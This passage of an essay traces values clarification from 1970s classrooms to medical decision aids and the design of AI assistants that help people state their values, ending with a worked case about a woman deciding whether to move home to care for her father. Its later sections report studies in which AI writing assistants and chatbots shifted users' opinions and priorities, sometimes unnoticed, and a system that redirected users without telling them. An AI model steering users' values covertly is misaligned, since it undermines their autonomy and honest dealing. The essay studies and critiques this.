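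Leming noticed that whenever researchers studied a character education programme in several classrooms, its effects differed considerably between classrooms. The effects of values clarification probably varied at least as much, since teachers could start using it after a single workshop. A trial with one or two teachers in each group would mostly measure differences between the teachers.

### Nobody had defined a clarified person

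Better trials would still have needed a definition of success. Dabdoub reports Lockwood's complaint that he couldn't identify exactly what the method was meant to achieve. Dabdoub also quotes a 1973 text by Kohlberg and Simon, which says nobody had assessed what good the work did because its developers had "no criteria of what developmental improvement would be". The philosopher Sanderse later asked how anyone could tell a person who had clarified her values a little from one who had clarified them a lot.

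After a term of lessons, the sixteen-year-old who says she values honesty but lies to her parents on Saturdays might stop lying. She might instead decide that independence matters more to her than honesty, and lie with a clearer conscience. Or she might realize that she doesn't know what she wants, and lose some self-confidence. A supporter of the method could call any of these outcomes clarification. On a self-esteem questionnaire, the second would probably look like a success and the third like a failure, though the third may involve the most honest thinking.

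A researcher could measure the lessons' effect by counting how many of a student's beliefs met all seven criteria before and after. But it isn't obvious that a person with nine values is better off than one with four. Dabdoub concedes that the method did have a kind of aim, which was to make people identify with their values and commit to them. As he says, this is hard to evaluate, and a method that accepts any value seems to encourage commitment to anything.

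Lockwood's finding about values can also be read in the method's favour. Teachers had promised not to push students towards any particular values, and if the lessons were neutral in effect, we would expect no systematic change in students' values, which is what Lockwood found. But lessons that students ignored would produce the same result. The finding also counts against critics such as Kilpatrick, who blamed the method for the moral confusion of a generation. If the lessons had a strong effect of that kind, the trials should have detected some of it.

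### Losing the schools

By the late 1970s and early 1980s, fewer people were buying books on values clarification or asking for courses and talks on it. According to Dabdoub, Kirschenbaum later joked that a school principal would rather be accused of having asbestos in the ceilings than of teaching values clarification.

Many parents and religious groups opposed the lessons. Christianity Today called the lessons "directed bull sessions" and complained that the discussion leader usually steered students towards the leader's own values. Parents still wanted schools to teach morality, but they wanted the teaching to be more definite. In a 1981 Gallup poll, 70 per cent of parents wanted public schools to teach values and ethical behaviour.

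White (1982), in *N.I.E. To Study 'Values Clarification'*, reports that the National Institute of Education, the federal government's education-research agency, planned that year to spend about $116,000 studying the method and its effects on students. The psychologist Paul Vitz would lead a group that included two lawyers from the Christian Legal Society. Two of the three outside experts who read the proposal opposed it, as did the institute's own professional staff. They doubted that the group was impartial and pointed out that it included no schoolteacher.

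The institute's acting director, Robert Sweet, chose the project anyway. He wrote that values education had become a discipline "based on moral relativism", and he told White that lessons on self-esteem and values were taking time away from other teaching. Vitz said he wanted to see whether the method taught relativism, which he said schools could not allow "unless that's what the parents want to be taught". White already describes values clarification as a technique that had been popular in the early 1970s, so the study could hardly have caused its decline.

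### Evidence, argument and politics

Trial results were probably the least important reason schools dropped values clarification. If schools had been choosing by evidence, they would have moved to Kohlberg's dilemma discussions, which had a much better record. Most eventually turned instead to character education, which teaches named virtues openly and had very little evidence behind it at the time. The poor results did hurt supporters of values clarification, who had no proven benefits to cite in response to complaints.

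The philosophical arguments seem to have mattered more, though mostly indirectly. Few parents can have read Lockwood in an education journal, but by 1982 the charge of relativism had reached parents, church groups and a federal official. It was short enough to repeat at a school board meeting, while supporters needed several careful distinctions to answer it.

Politics made the charge damaging to schools. Teachers had adopted values clarification partly because it let them discuss moral questions without being accused of imposing their views. Once the method itself drew angry complaints from parents, it had lost its main practical advantage, and principals had no good reason to defend it. This explanation fits the dates and Kirschenbaum's joke, but it is a reconstruction, and a survey of principals who dropped the method would be better evidence.

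### What Harmin and Kirschenbaum came to think

Merrill Harmin wrote in 1988 that he and his colleagues should have "presented a more balanced picture" and should have stressed that students need to adopt society's moral values as well as clarify their own (quoted in Dabdoub, from the "Schools, Parents, and Values" issue of ASCD's journal *Educational Leadership*).

This was more limited than a recantation, though later writers sometimes treat it as one. In *Knowing When to Speak Out And When to Listen*, his introduction to the same issue, Brandt (1988) reports that Harmin thought people had sometimes misunderstood and misused the method, but insisted it was still valid. Harmin now advised teachers to challenge students in some situations and not in others. He also sat on an ASCD panel that urged schools to agree on a set of values with their communities and actively instil them.

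Brandt defends Harmin's mixture with a story about his own father, a farmer who left school in the sixth grade. When the children described their exploits at supper, he seldom criticized them. A few days later, while they were cleaning out the barn, he might mention something they had said and talk about the right thing to do. The children never mistook his silence for approval, because they knew what he believed. He would not have taken a few extra bushels of the landlord's corn. A teacher who sees a class for a few hours a week and has been trained to keep her opinions to herself can't rely on her students knowing what she believes.

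Kirschenbaum went further and joined the character education movement. In 2000 he admitted that he had been so anxious to avoid authoritarian moralizing that he had refused to see the harm his approach might do. He thought the method's flaw was that it took traditional values for granted.

The diagnosis is plausible, and it explains how the method could suit Brandt's family and fail in a class where few children had anyone like his father. But Kirschenbaum had not tested it. If he was right, students with a firm moral upbringing should have gained more from the lessons than others, and researchers could have checked this by analysing the two groups separately. He also assumed that the lessons had done harm, but the trials had shown neither harm nor benefit.

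### The record of character education

The psychologist Thomas Lickona helped lead the return to teaching virtues. *My 45-Year Journey as a Moral and Character Educator* (Lickona, 2014) describes his work with philosophers and educators at the Catholic University of America in the mid-1980s, and his visits to schools across the United States and Canada during a sabbatical in 1985. He published *Educating for Character* in 1991 and opened a centre that trained teachers three years later.

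Lickona had doubted non-directive teaching since his doctoral research. He asked six-year-olds who was naughtier, a boy who smashed one cup on purpose or a boy who broke eight by accident. He then tried four ways of getting them to consider intentions. Three followed Jean Piaget's theory that children work such things out for themselves, mostly with other children. In the fourth, Lickona simply explained why intentions matter. All four worked, and the effect was still there a month later. But the children who got the explanation improved most on stories like the one about the cups, and were best at applying the idea to stories about lying.

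The experiment is evidence that children can sometimes learn morality by being told. But Lickona was teaching a point that most adults agree on. Explanation can't work the same way for someone torn between a career and a sick parent, because there may be no agreed answer to explain.

Schools had tried direct moral teaching on a large scale before. In the 1920s, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May tested 10,865 American children, mostly in grades five to eight, by giving them chances to cheat and to help others. According to Leming's ASCD article, children's honesty in one situation did not predict their honesty in another well. Hartshorne and May concluded that urging children to be honest had no necessary connection with how they behaved.

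The new programmes had mixed results too. In Weber County, Utah, teachers reported a large fall in bad behaviour over two years, while it rose in comparison schools. But these teachers were running the programme, so they had reason to hope for improvement. The Child Development Project in San Ramon, California, had a stronger evaluation, which followed children from kindergarten. After five years, these children were more considerate of other people's needs than children in comparison schools, but no less likely to behave badly. When researchers followed some of them into junior high school, only 11 of 105 comparisons favoured the programme. That success rate of about 10 per cent is lower than the 20 per cent often held against values clarification, although it comes from one programme and from tests made after the children had left it.

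In 2007 the US Department of Education finished a review of 41 character education programmes. Education Week's *Proof of Positive Effect Found for Only a Few Character Programs* reports that only 18 of 93 studies met the department's standards, and that these covered 13 programmes. Reviewers rated two of the 13 as positive and seven as potentially positive, so supporters can fairly say that most of the properly tested programmes did reasonably well. The other 28 had no study that met the standards, so the review could not show whether they worked. Marvin Berkowitz, a professor of character education, accepted the standards as scientifically fair but thought they excluded useful evidence. His own review had found 33 promising programmes.

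Alfie Kohn, a writer on education, objected to what many of these programmes taught and how they taught it. *How Not to Teach Values* (Kohn, 1997) describes a Californian school that gave well-behaved classes "Bonus Bucks" towards an ice cream party, and a Chicago kindergarten whose first rule was "We will obey the teachers." It cites experiments in which children rewarded for kindness became less likely to go on being kind, apparently because they put their behaviour down to the reward. It also quotes Edward Wynne, a leader of the movement, as saying that school "is and should and must be inherently indoctrinative".

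Kohn chose his examples to make a case, and some programmes don't fit his description. The Child Development Project, for example, relied on cooperation and discussion rather than prizes, though its results were also mixed. But his central objection is sound. A child who can pick the right answer about obedience in a multiple-choice test may not know why obedience is good or when it isn't. Programmes of the kind Kohn visited told students what to value without explaining why, and values clarification often gave no reasons either, because teachers withheld their views.

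### Values clarification in medicine

By 1997, according to Kohn, values clarification in schools survived mainly in conservative polemics. Meanwhile, it was gaining ground in medicine. A patient's best choice of treatment often depends on what they care about, such as a longer life or a more comfortable one. Patient decision aids, which may be leaflets, websites or structured conversations, explain the options and often include an exercise to help patients work out what matters to them.

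*Clarifying Values* (Witteman, Ndjaboue and colleagues, 2021) defines values as whatever matters to a person in relation to a health decision, which can include religious beliefs, worries about side effects or the difficulty of fitting treatment around a job. This definition is much looser than Raths's, but the goal is much more precise. An exercise succeeds if more patients choose the option that fits what they said they cared about.

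The researchers screened 30,648 records and found 33 articles describing randomized trials of 43 exercises. Across the 11 studies with data suitable for pooling, the exercises reduced the share of patients whose choice conflicted with their stated values by 4 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 2 to 6). About one person in 25 therefore made a choice that fit their values better because of the exercise. The exercises also reduced how conflicted patients felt about their decision by 0.20 standard deviations.

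These are small effects, but for an exercise that may take a few minutes they are worth having. The type of exercise that did best for fit between values and choices was multicriteria decision analysis. Patients say how important each feature of a treatment is, and a program calculates how well each option suits them:

fit of an option = (importance of feature 1 × score on feature 1) + (importance of feature 2 × score on feature 2) + …

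Suppose a woman with a bad knee divides ten points between two goals, giving 6 to pain relief and 4 to avoiding an operation. If surgery scores 0.9 for pain relief and 0 for avoiding an operation, its fit is 5.4. If medication scores 0.4 and 1 on the same two goals, its fit is 6.4, so medication suits her better. If she had divided her points 8 and 2, surgery would have been the better fit, at 7.2 to 5.2.

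This also suggests caution about the method's success. If researchers check her choice against the same ratings, she will appear to have followed her values whenever she follows the program's advice, even if she gave the ratings without much thought. Only 12 of the 43 trials measured how well people's choices fit their values, and in 18 of the 43, people were imagining a decision they didn't face.

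Individual trials that Witteman and colleagues reviewed had very different results:

| Decision | Exercise | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How to give birth after a previous caesarean (742 women) | Decision analysis | Less conflict about the decision, and more vaginal births |
| Whether to take hormones after menopause (201 women) | Weighing pros and cons | No effect on clarity, conflict or fit with values |
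| Whether and how to be screened for bowel cancer (614 adults) | Rating and ranking | More importance placed on reducing risk, but no change in intention to be screened |
| End-of-life care (99 people with advanced cancer) | Open discussion | Better communication, but more distress |

In the screening trial, the exercise seems to have changed what people said mattered to them, so medical exercises aren't guaranteed to be neutral in effect either. The extra vaginal births are harder to judge, because if many women had previously accepted another caesarean they didn't want, a good exercise would shift choices toward vaginal birth without changing anyone's values.

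In a newer trial, Yılmaz, Pieterse and colleagues (2024) tested an exercise whose questions adapt to a patient's earlier answers (*Use of Adaptive Conjoint Analysis–Based Values Clarification in a Patient Decision Aid*). Patients who used it did not feel clearer about their values or less conflicted, but their choices fitted their values better. The researchers would have missed this benefit if they had asked only how patients felt.

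### Judging AI assistants by what they write

Deciding what counts as success is a problem for researchers who evaluate AI assistants, as it was for the classroom researchers. In *The Art of Midwifery in LLMs*, Wu, Wang and Liu (2026) argue that an AI "moral assistant" should be judged by how far it helps users develop their own moral judgement. They compared four personas, or sets of instructions about character. The Socratic persona asked probing questions, the Guardian Angel offered sympathy, and the Rational Counselor analysed costs and principles. They told the fourth, the Virtue Exemplar, to combine all three approaches as the situation required.

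Each of the 360 cases in the comparison is one reply from a model, not a person seeking help. The researchers tested five models with every combination of the four personas and six scripted dilemmas, such as whether to report fraud at work. This produced 120 conversations, each with three prepared messages and a reply to each message. In the last message, the researchers always asked what the model itself would choose.

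Two people rated a fifth of the conversations together, and the lead researcher rated the rest alone. They had removed the names of the personas and models, though a reply full of probing questions is easy enough to recognize. They scored the text from 1 to 7 on six qualities: support for autonomy, help with reasoning, recognition of emotion, value neutrality, constructive challenge and building a relationship. The researchers averaged these scores and multiplied the average by a "balance" score, which penalizes personas that are good at some things and bad at others. The formula is simpler than it looks:

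final score = average × (1 − spread / average) = average − spread

where the spread is the standard deviation of the six scores.

| Persona | Average | Spread | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socratic | 5.95 | 1.35 | 4.60 |
| Guardian Angel | 5.92 | 1.05 | 4.86 |
| Rational Counselor | 4.02 | 0.90 | 3.13 |
| Virtue Exemplar | 5.64 | 0.28 | 5.36 |

Wu and colleagues rate the Virtue Exemplar best overall, but it came third on the plain average and won because of the penalty. With a penalty a third as large, the Guardian Angel would have come first. The researchers had instructed the Virtue Exemplar to balance the other three approaches, so its balanced scores mainly show that the models followed instructions.

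In the value neutrality scale's example of a top-scoring reply, the model tells the user that it can't say what is right because "value judgments are subjective". Neutrality doesn't require that claim, so the scale rewards an assistant for asserting the relativism that critics found in the 1972 handbook.

The scores may help check whether a model keeps to its assigned role. They can't show whether a reply helped anyone, just as a transcript of a skilful values clarification lesson can't show what the students learned.

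### Outcomes for an assistant's users

Medical researchers have begun to involve patients when they evaluate AI decision aids. *An LLM-based decision aid for collaborative decision-making in juvenile idiopathic arthritis* (2026) describes a feasibility study of a system that suggests up to two drug treatment plans based on a patient's preferences and clinical data. Specialists and another language model assessed the system, and the researchers evaluated it separately with patients. To find out whether such a system helps people act on their values, researchers would also have to track what patients chose and how they felt about it later.

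The same could be done for someone deciding whether to move cities. Researchers could record her priorities before the conversation, see what she decides, and ask six months later whether she regrets it. They would need a comparison group, because most people come to terms with their decisions whether or not anyone helped them. They would also need the earlier record of her priorities, because the chatbots tested by Rahman and colleagues shifted people's priorities. If researchers recorded priorities only after the conversation, an assistant could score well by helping users act on values it had just changed.

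The trials would have to be large. If 20 per cent of people normally make a choice that conflicts with their values, and an assistant reduces this to 16 per cent, researchers would need about 1,450 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. A company with millions of users could recruit that many people, which would have been difficult for any classroom trial in the 1970s.

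Whether a choice fits a person's own values is still an incomplete measure of success, because it works best when the choice mainly affects that person. A patient who picks the wrong knee treatment bears most of the consequences. A man who keeps his sister from their dying father may be acting exactly as his values require, and by this measure his decision would count as a success. To evaluate a decision like his, researchers would also have to find out how it affected his sister.

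## Designing an assistant that helps people state their values

Such a trial first requires an assistant worth testing. Its designers will have to choose what it asks and leaves out, so they need to decide which kinds of influence to reduce and which to admit to. Educators and philosophers faced the same decision before chatbots existed, and some settled for a limited neutrality that they could define.

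### Stenhouse's neutral chair

The British educationist Lawrence Stenhouse directed the Humanities Curriculum Project from 1967 to 1972, while values clarification was spreading in the United States. The project helped schools teach pupils aged 14 to 16 about controversial subjects such as war, poverty and relations between the sexes. Pupils discussed packs of evidence that might include newspaper articles, poems, photographs and statistics. The teacher chaired the discussion without arguing for a view.

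Stenhouse gave the chair more to do than a values clarification teacher had. The chair protected minority opinions, asked pupils to support their claims, and brought in evidence for views that nobody in the room held. Stenhouse acknowledged that this role involved values, since he wanted teachers to be committed to reasoning and to a fair hearing. But he thought they should keep their opinions on the issue to themselves, because pupils might accept them on the teacher's authority. The project also encouraged teachers to listen to tapes of their lessons and check whether they had interrupted pupils or pushed the group towards agreement.

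The philosopher Mary Warnock objected in 1975 that pupils learn to draw conclusions from evidence partly by watching someone do it, and that a teacher who never reaches a conclusion can't show them how. Whoever assembles the pack also decides much of what pupils will take seriously. Race was the hardest subject, because neutrality about it could look like tolerance of prejudice. The Schools Council, one of the project's funders, declined to publish the pack on race.

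Stenhouse's reason for restraint applies even more strongly to an assistant with millions of users. But he could rely on other pupils to argue back, while in a private conversation only the assistant can do that.

### Fisher's eight approximations

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that a moderate position is still a position, and that saying nothing tends to help whichever side is already stronger. This also applies within families, where silence leaves relatives' pressure in place. According to *Embracing Contradiction* (2025), the political philosopher John Rawls also thought neutrality of effect was impossible, because institutions such as schools inevitably favour some ways of life.

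Fisher and her co-authors don't conclude that designers should give up. They borrow the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality comes in degrees, and propose eight ways of getting closer to it:

| Technique | What the system does | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Declines to answer | The user gets no help |
| Avoidance | Gives related information without answering | The reply can confuse, or seem to endorse a fact it mentions |
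| Reasonable pluralism | Presents all the reasonable views | Someone must decide what is reasonable, and the reply gets long |
| Output transparency | Answers, but labels the answer as biased | The bias can still influence people |
| Uniform neutrality | Responds alike whoever is asking | The advice can't be tailored |
| Reflective neutrality | Mirrors the user's own leaning | The user's biases may harden |
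| System transparency | Publishes the system's general leanings | The leanings remain |
| Neutrality through diversity | Relies on many systems with different leanings | People may not compare them |

These techniques were designed for politics, and some transfer badly to personal decisions. Reflective neutrality takes its name from therapists who repeat patients' thoughts back to them. An assistant that did this for someone who felt guilty about a parent would mostly reinforce the guilt. The techniques also conflict, since a system can't both treat everyone alike and mirror each person's leaning. A designer has to choose between them at each step of the conversation.

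### Assistants that only ask questions

The best-known design in philosophy is the Socratic assistant, which Lara and Deckers proposed in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (2019) to help people reason about ethics without telling them what to do. It would check users' facts, concepts and logic, remind them of their personal limitations and advise them on carrying out their decisions. In *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (2021), Lara defends the idea by appeal to autonomy. In his view, people are autonomous when they identify with their values after thinking about them and have the resolve to act on them. He therefore rejects assistants that steer people by exploiting mental shortcuts, even if users remain free to refuse.

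The proposal also has the assistant assess whether a user's judgement is ethically plausible. *AI Moral Enhancement* points out that this brings in moral content, although Lara and Deckers wanted the assistant to present it neutrally. Continual questioning isn't neutral either. Many people regard "he's my father" as a complete reason for helping someone, but an assistant that keeps asking why implies that this reason needs further justification.

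Tarvirdians, Chandrasegaran and colleagues (2026), in *Reflecti-Mate*, built and tested a system of roughly this kind. They recruited 128 people who were facing a major decision, such as whether to have a child or care for a relative. Participants first wrote down their thoughts alone, then answered at least ten questions from one of two chatbots. Neither gave advice. Reflecti-Mate sorted each thought into one of three main categories: internal (feelings and personal values), experiential (past events) and external (facts, constraints and other people). It measured the attention given to a category by counting thoughts and the details that supported them:

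attention to a category = sum over its thoughts of (1 + number of supporting details)

Suppose Ruth is deciding whether to leave her job and move home to care for her father, who has Parkinson's disease. Her notes contain three practical points, about salary, rent and the distance to a hospital, each with two details, so the external category scores 3 × (1 + 2) = 9. One remark about guilt, with one detail, gives the internal category a score of 2, and the experiential category scores 0. To broaden the conversation, Reflecti-Mate would ask Ruth about past experiences.

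The other chatbot ran on the same small model, Phi-4, and was instructed to help users combine "head, heart, and gut", but it did not keep such a tally. Its users wrote in more analytical language (d = 0.51), while Reflecti-Mate's users used more words associated with emotion (d = 0.35) and intuition (d = 0.24). In the Reflecti-Mate group, 72 per cent agreed that the questions had helped them combine all three, compared with 44 per cent in the other group.

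Tarvirdians and colleagues conclude that instructions can't replace a running record of what the user has covered. A larger model might follow the instructions better, though. The word counts are also weaker evidence than they seem. Reflecti-Mate's scripted questions asked about emotions and past experiences, and the researchers counted past-tense verbs as a sign of intuition, so anyone who answered the questions would have tended to use the words being counted. The study did not measure whether people's values or decisions changed.

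### Widening and auditing the considerations

A running record could reduce the unequal attention that may have shifted people's priorities in earlier experiments, but its categories have to suit the purpose. Reflecti-Mate put other people in the same category as rent and salary, so Ruth could score highly on "external" thoughts without mentioning what her father wants. One of its stock questions also asks about "external constraints", a term that doesn't suit a sick parent.

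An assistant that helps people state their values would do better to start from the people affected by a decision. It could list them, check whether the user has considered what each would gain, lose or want, then use Schwartz's four groups to look for kinds of value nobody has mentioned. This makes conversations longer, and Fisher and colleagues warn that covering every view can overwhelm people. The checklist also rests on a theory of what matters, though users and outside critics can at least read it.

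Developers also need to audit what the assistant does, much as Stenhouse's teachers listened to their tapes. They could borrow the idea of uniform neutrality and change one detail of a case at a time. For example, they could replace Ruth with a son, or have her say she is inclined to stay in the city, and check whether the assistant raises the same considerations and questions the user as hard. *Values in Conflict* (2026), a commentary by the peace-building organization IFIT, offers a draft scale for part of this audit. A model scores 0 if it treats one side of a conflict of values as irrational, backward or immoral by default, and 3 if it can argue for both in good faith.

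Developers should also count what the assistant raises across many conversations. If it begins with the user's own prospects in 52 per cent of 10,000 comparable conversations, that share is four standard errors above half, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Someone still has to justify half as the target, because the count can't show that it is the right share.

### Disclosing the assistant's leanings

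An assistant could tell users about its leanings at the start, so that they can allow for them. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues, 2026) tested a simple version of this with 149 people in India and the United States. Participants wrote two short texts, for example about a favourite food or asking a boss for leave, while GPT-4o suggested how to continue. Three of the four groups first saw a bar chart of "the AI's values", which the researchers based on GPT-4o's answers to 15 questions from an international survey.

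The AI wrote an average of 36 per cent of the final text in the group that saw no chart and 24 per cent, about a third less, in the group that saw the chart straight away. The average reduction across the three chart groups was 20 per cent, but the other two chart groups did not differ reliably from the group without a chart. One of those two groups saw the AI's values beside their own, which the researchers had expected to work best.

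The successful group also answered a questionnaire about their own values after writing, while everyone else answered it beforehand, so the chart may not explain the whole difference. The analysis also seems to have treated each person's two texts as independent. If people's reliance on the AI in one text had a correlation of about 0.4 or more with their reliance in the other, the result would no longer pass the researchers' threshold.

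Even taken at face value, the experiment shows that people accepted less of the AI's text, but not that they were better protected from its values. Most of the suggestions were neutral on the values in the chart, so participants noticing and rejecting a slant can't be the whole reason they accepted less. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the chart may not represent the AI's real values.

Fisher and colleagues suggest a "Political Nutrition Label" that breaks a system's leanings down by type and source. For an assistant like Ruth's, a measured effect on users would be more useful than a model's survey answers. A notice might say that people who discussed dilemmas with similar assistants gave more weight to personal success straight afterwards. It would be easy to add and would help users see which way to correct, though some might correct too far.

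### Warnings about bias

Telling people to be careful has not worked well. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues had 1,506 people write about whether social media is good for society. People whose AI writing assistant favoured one side were more likely to support that side in their writing and in their opinions afterwards.

The 2026 study by Williams-Ceci and colleagues extended this work to subjects such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that biased suggestions shifted the views of over 2,500 participants by almost half a point on a five-point scale. The views of people who accepted none of the suggestions also shifted. About three-quarters of those who had AI help called the suggestions reasonable and balanced. The researchers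 tried warning people before they wrote and telling them about the bias afterwards, but co-author Mor Naaman says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* that "nothing helped".

A more pointed warning can make an assistant somewhat less persuasive. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT try to correct 2,144 Americans' misconceptions about economics, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Among people who had read a strongly worded message that ChatGPT was biased against their own party, it fell by 0.86 points, which is 28 per cent less. A milder version of the message reduced the effect by 23 per cent, and both versions reduced it more than a notice about bias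 in general.

These warnings made people argue with the chatbot more, which might appeal to designers of an assistant that helps people state their values. But the chatbot was trying to correct errors, so the warned participants kept more of their mistaken beliefs, and their trust in AI fell. The warnings also drew on party loyalty, and few people would react as strongly to being told that an assistant slightly favours independence. Warnings can supplement efforts to make an assistant less biased, but they can't adequately replace those efforts.

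### Asking again after a delay

Rahman and colleagues suggest recording people's priorities beforehand, asking about them separately from the conversation, or checking them again later to tell a brief shift from a lasting view. Naaman does something similar himself, turning to AI only after writing down his own thoughts.

The later question should use different words and come without a reminder of the earlier answer. A plain form would be better than another chat, which might produce the same shift. If the answers differ, the assistant should show the user both. It has no reason to assume the second is more authentic because, as *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* notes, people's values often change and they may never have put them into words.

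Matching answers aren't conclusive either. In the Hong Kong experiment, the effects of a persuasive chatbot lasted at least two weeks, so a user could give the same answer twice because the first conversation had changed their mind. Some decisions also can't wait. If a hospital wants to discharge Ruth's father on Friday, she can't take three weeks to find out whether her priorities are stable.

### Comparing values with past conduct

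An assistant can also compare what people say with what they have done. This would catch a flattering self-description that someone might simply repeat in a second interview, but behavior is hard to interpret. Economists sometimes treat choices as evidence of what people want, a method known as revealed preference. Edelman and colleagues object that choices mix values with impulses, addiction and social pressure. Researchers can exclude choices made under distorting conditions, but somebody has to decide which conditions those are.

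Suppose Ruth tells the assistant that her father comes first, but she visited him only twice last year. Perhaps she cares less than she thinks, or perhaps she worked most weekends and couldn't afford the train. The assistant should mention the visits and ask why there were so few. If it lowered "family" in her profile without asking, it might misread a lack of time or money as indifference. The question may still make her feel accused, and she may move home partly to prove that her father does come first.

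### Challenging an answer openly

An assistant that never disagrees can leave a one-sided story unchanged, but changing the subject after an unwelcome answer steers people without their noticing. Reflecti-Mate redirected users without telling them. In a follow-up, *Why This and Not That?* (2026), the agent paused where it would have redirected them, described the pattern it had detected, and asked whether they recognized it. Users who disagreed could describe a different pattern, and all users could choose what to discuss next.

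The same approach could work for disagreements about values. The assistant would say what it disagrees with and why, make clear that this is its own view, and ask for a reply. Warnock's complaint about the neutral teacher would apply less, because the user would see how someone gets from reasons to a conclusion.

An assistant that challenges people openly still influences them. One participant in the study by Yun and colleagues seemed to accept a fluent explanation of a value he had never discussed, and others may agree with a challenge out of politeness. Users may also dislike being challenged. Ten of Reflecti-Mate's 128 participants complained that they had wanted advice or that the agent only asked questions, and people who want advice may be no happier with objections than with questions. A designer could let users ask for the assistant's opinion, preferably after they have written down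 their own.

### Values the assistant will not treat as optional

An assistant should hold a few values regardless of what the user prefers. Otherwise it would have the same difficulty as the teacher who could only ask whether a cruel plan had been freely chosen. Fisher and colleagues take this approach in politics. They wrote 48 questions based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and decided that a model should answer them directly instead of presenting several sides. GPT-4o answered 65 per cent of them directly, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave several viewpoints on 69 per cent. The researchers chose the standard themselves, but a balanced discussion of slavery seems unlikely to help a user.

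For personal decisions, which seldom involve slavery, a short list of the assistant's commitments might include not deceiving the user, not helping with serious harm to others, and counting the interests of people who aren't in the conversation. If Ruth planned to pay for her move with her father's savings without telling him, the assistant would object and explain that the money is his.

Developers' published rules already commit an assistant to some values, but a user may never have read them. An assistant that helps people state their values should therefore list its own before the conversation begins. Each value on the list makes the assistant less neutral about content, and a long list would make it moralize, so the list should be short. It should not include, for example, a rule that adults should live independently of their parents. Even a short list that includes giving weight to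 people outside the conversation may add to the burden on a user who already gives up too much for them.

### Rewarding more than approval

Careful instructions will achieve little if training rewards the opposite behaviour. Users' approval is not a reliable measure of an assistant's influence, as the earlier experiments found, and companies have commercial reasons to use even cruder measures. Edelman and colleagues describe how a recommendation system reduces a wish for meaningful connection to an engagement figure, which the company reduces to daily active users and its investors to quarterly revenue. Each measure contains less information about what the person wanted than the one before.

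Developers could keep using users' ratings to measure clarity and courtesy. They could also reward a model for treating reversed versions of a case alike, for mentioning people the user has left out, and for producing records of their values that users still accept months later. These data take longer to collect and cost more than thumbs-up ratings.

A model that permanently persuaded people would also score well on the last measure, so developers would again need a comparison group that thought about the same decision without the assistant. If the assistant's users consistently ended up with different priorities from that group, their satisfaction would not show whether the difference was an improvement.

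### Moving home to care for a parent

Ruth is 41 and manages a pharmacy three hours from her father, who lives alone. Her employer has offered her a promotion. Her brother lives near their father and has two young children. Before the conversation, the assistant shows Ruth its short list of fixed values and a notice about the leanings that tests have found in it. It then asks her to write down her thoughts and saves what she writes without changing it.

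Ruth reads the assistant's list of considerations and writes that she will probably go, because her brother has children and looking after parents is what daughters do. The assistant challenges this. Ruth then phones her father, who says he would like her nearby but not in his house.

| Step | Wording | Where influence remains |
|---|---|---|
| Opening question | "What are you deciding, and what matters to you about it? Write as much as you like before I add anything." | The question treats the move as Ruth's own decision. Some families would expect to decide together. |
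| Considerations | "In no particular order: what your father wants, and whether anyone has asked him; the care he may need in a year; what your brother or paid carers could do; your promotion; the friends you'd leave; whether you think a child owes a parent this at any cost. What's missing?" | Someone chose the items and their wording. The last one presents duty as something Ruth may or may not believe in. |
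| Challenge | "I disagree with one step. You've excused your brother because he has children, but that doesn't mean all the care should fall to you. That's my view of what's fair. What might I be missing?" | The assistant brings in equality between siblings. A family that gives this duty to daughters would call it partisan. |
| Recorded value | "Provisional, for this decision only: I put being near my father while he can enjoy it ahead of the promotion. I don't owe him this because I'm his daughter." | Ruth approved both sentences, but the second appeared only after the challenge. The record notes this. |
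| Later check | Three weeks later, on a plain form: "What matters most to you in choosing where to live this year?" | The conversation may have changed her view for good, and so may her family since then. |

Suppose Ruth answers on the form that she doesn't want her father to be alone and that being there is her job as his daughter. The assistant shows her this answer beside her first notes and the recorded value. She deletes the sentence about not owing him anything, keeps the one about being near him, and starts looking for a flat in his town.

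She may have returned to her own view or given in to her relatives after three weeks of phone calls. The assistant can't tell which from the form, but it can ask her. It shouldn't treat the deletion as a reason to repeat its challenge, since she has already heard and answered the argument.

The developers can test the assistant by running the same conversation with a son in Ruth's place, and again with a daughter who wants to take the promotion and leave the care to her brother. If the assistant tells Ruth that she is doing too much but never asks the other daughter whether she is doing too little, it is favouring one side. Ruth can't tell, because she sees only her own conversation.
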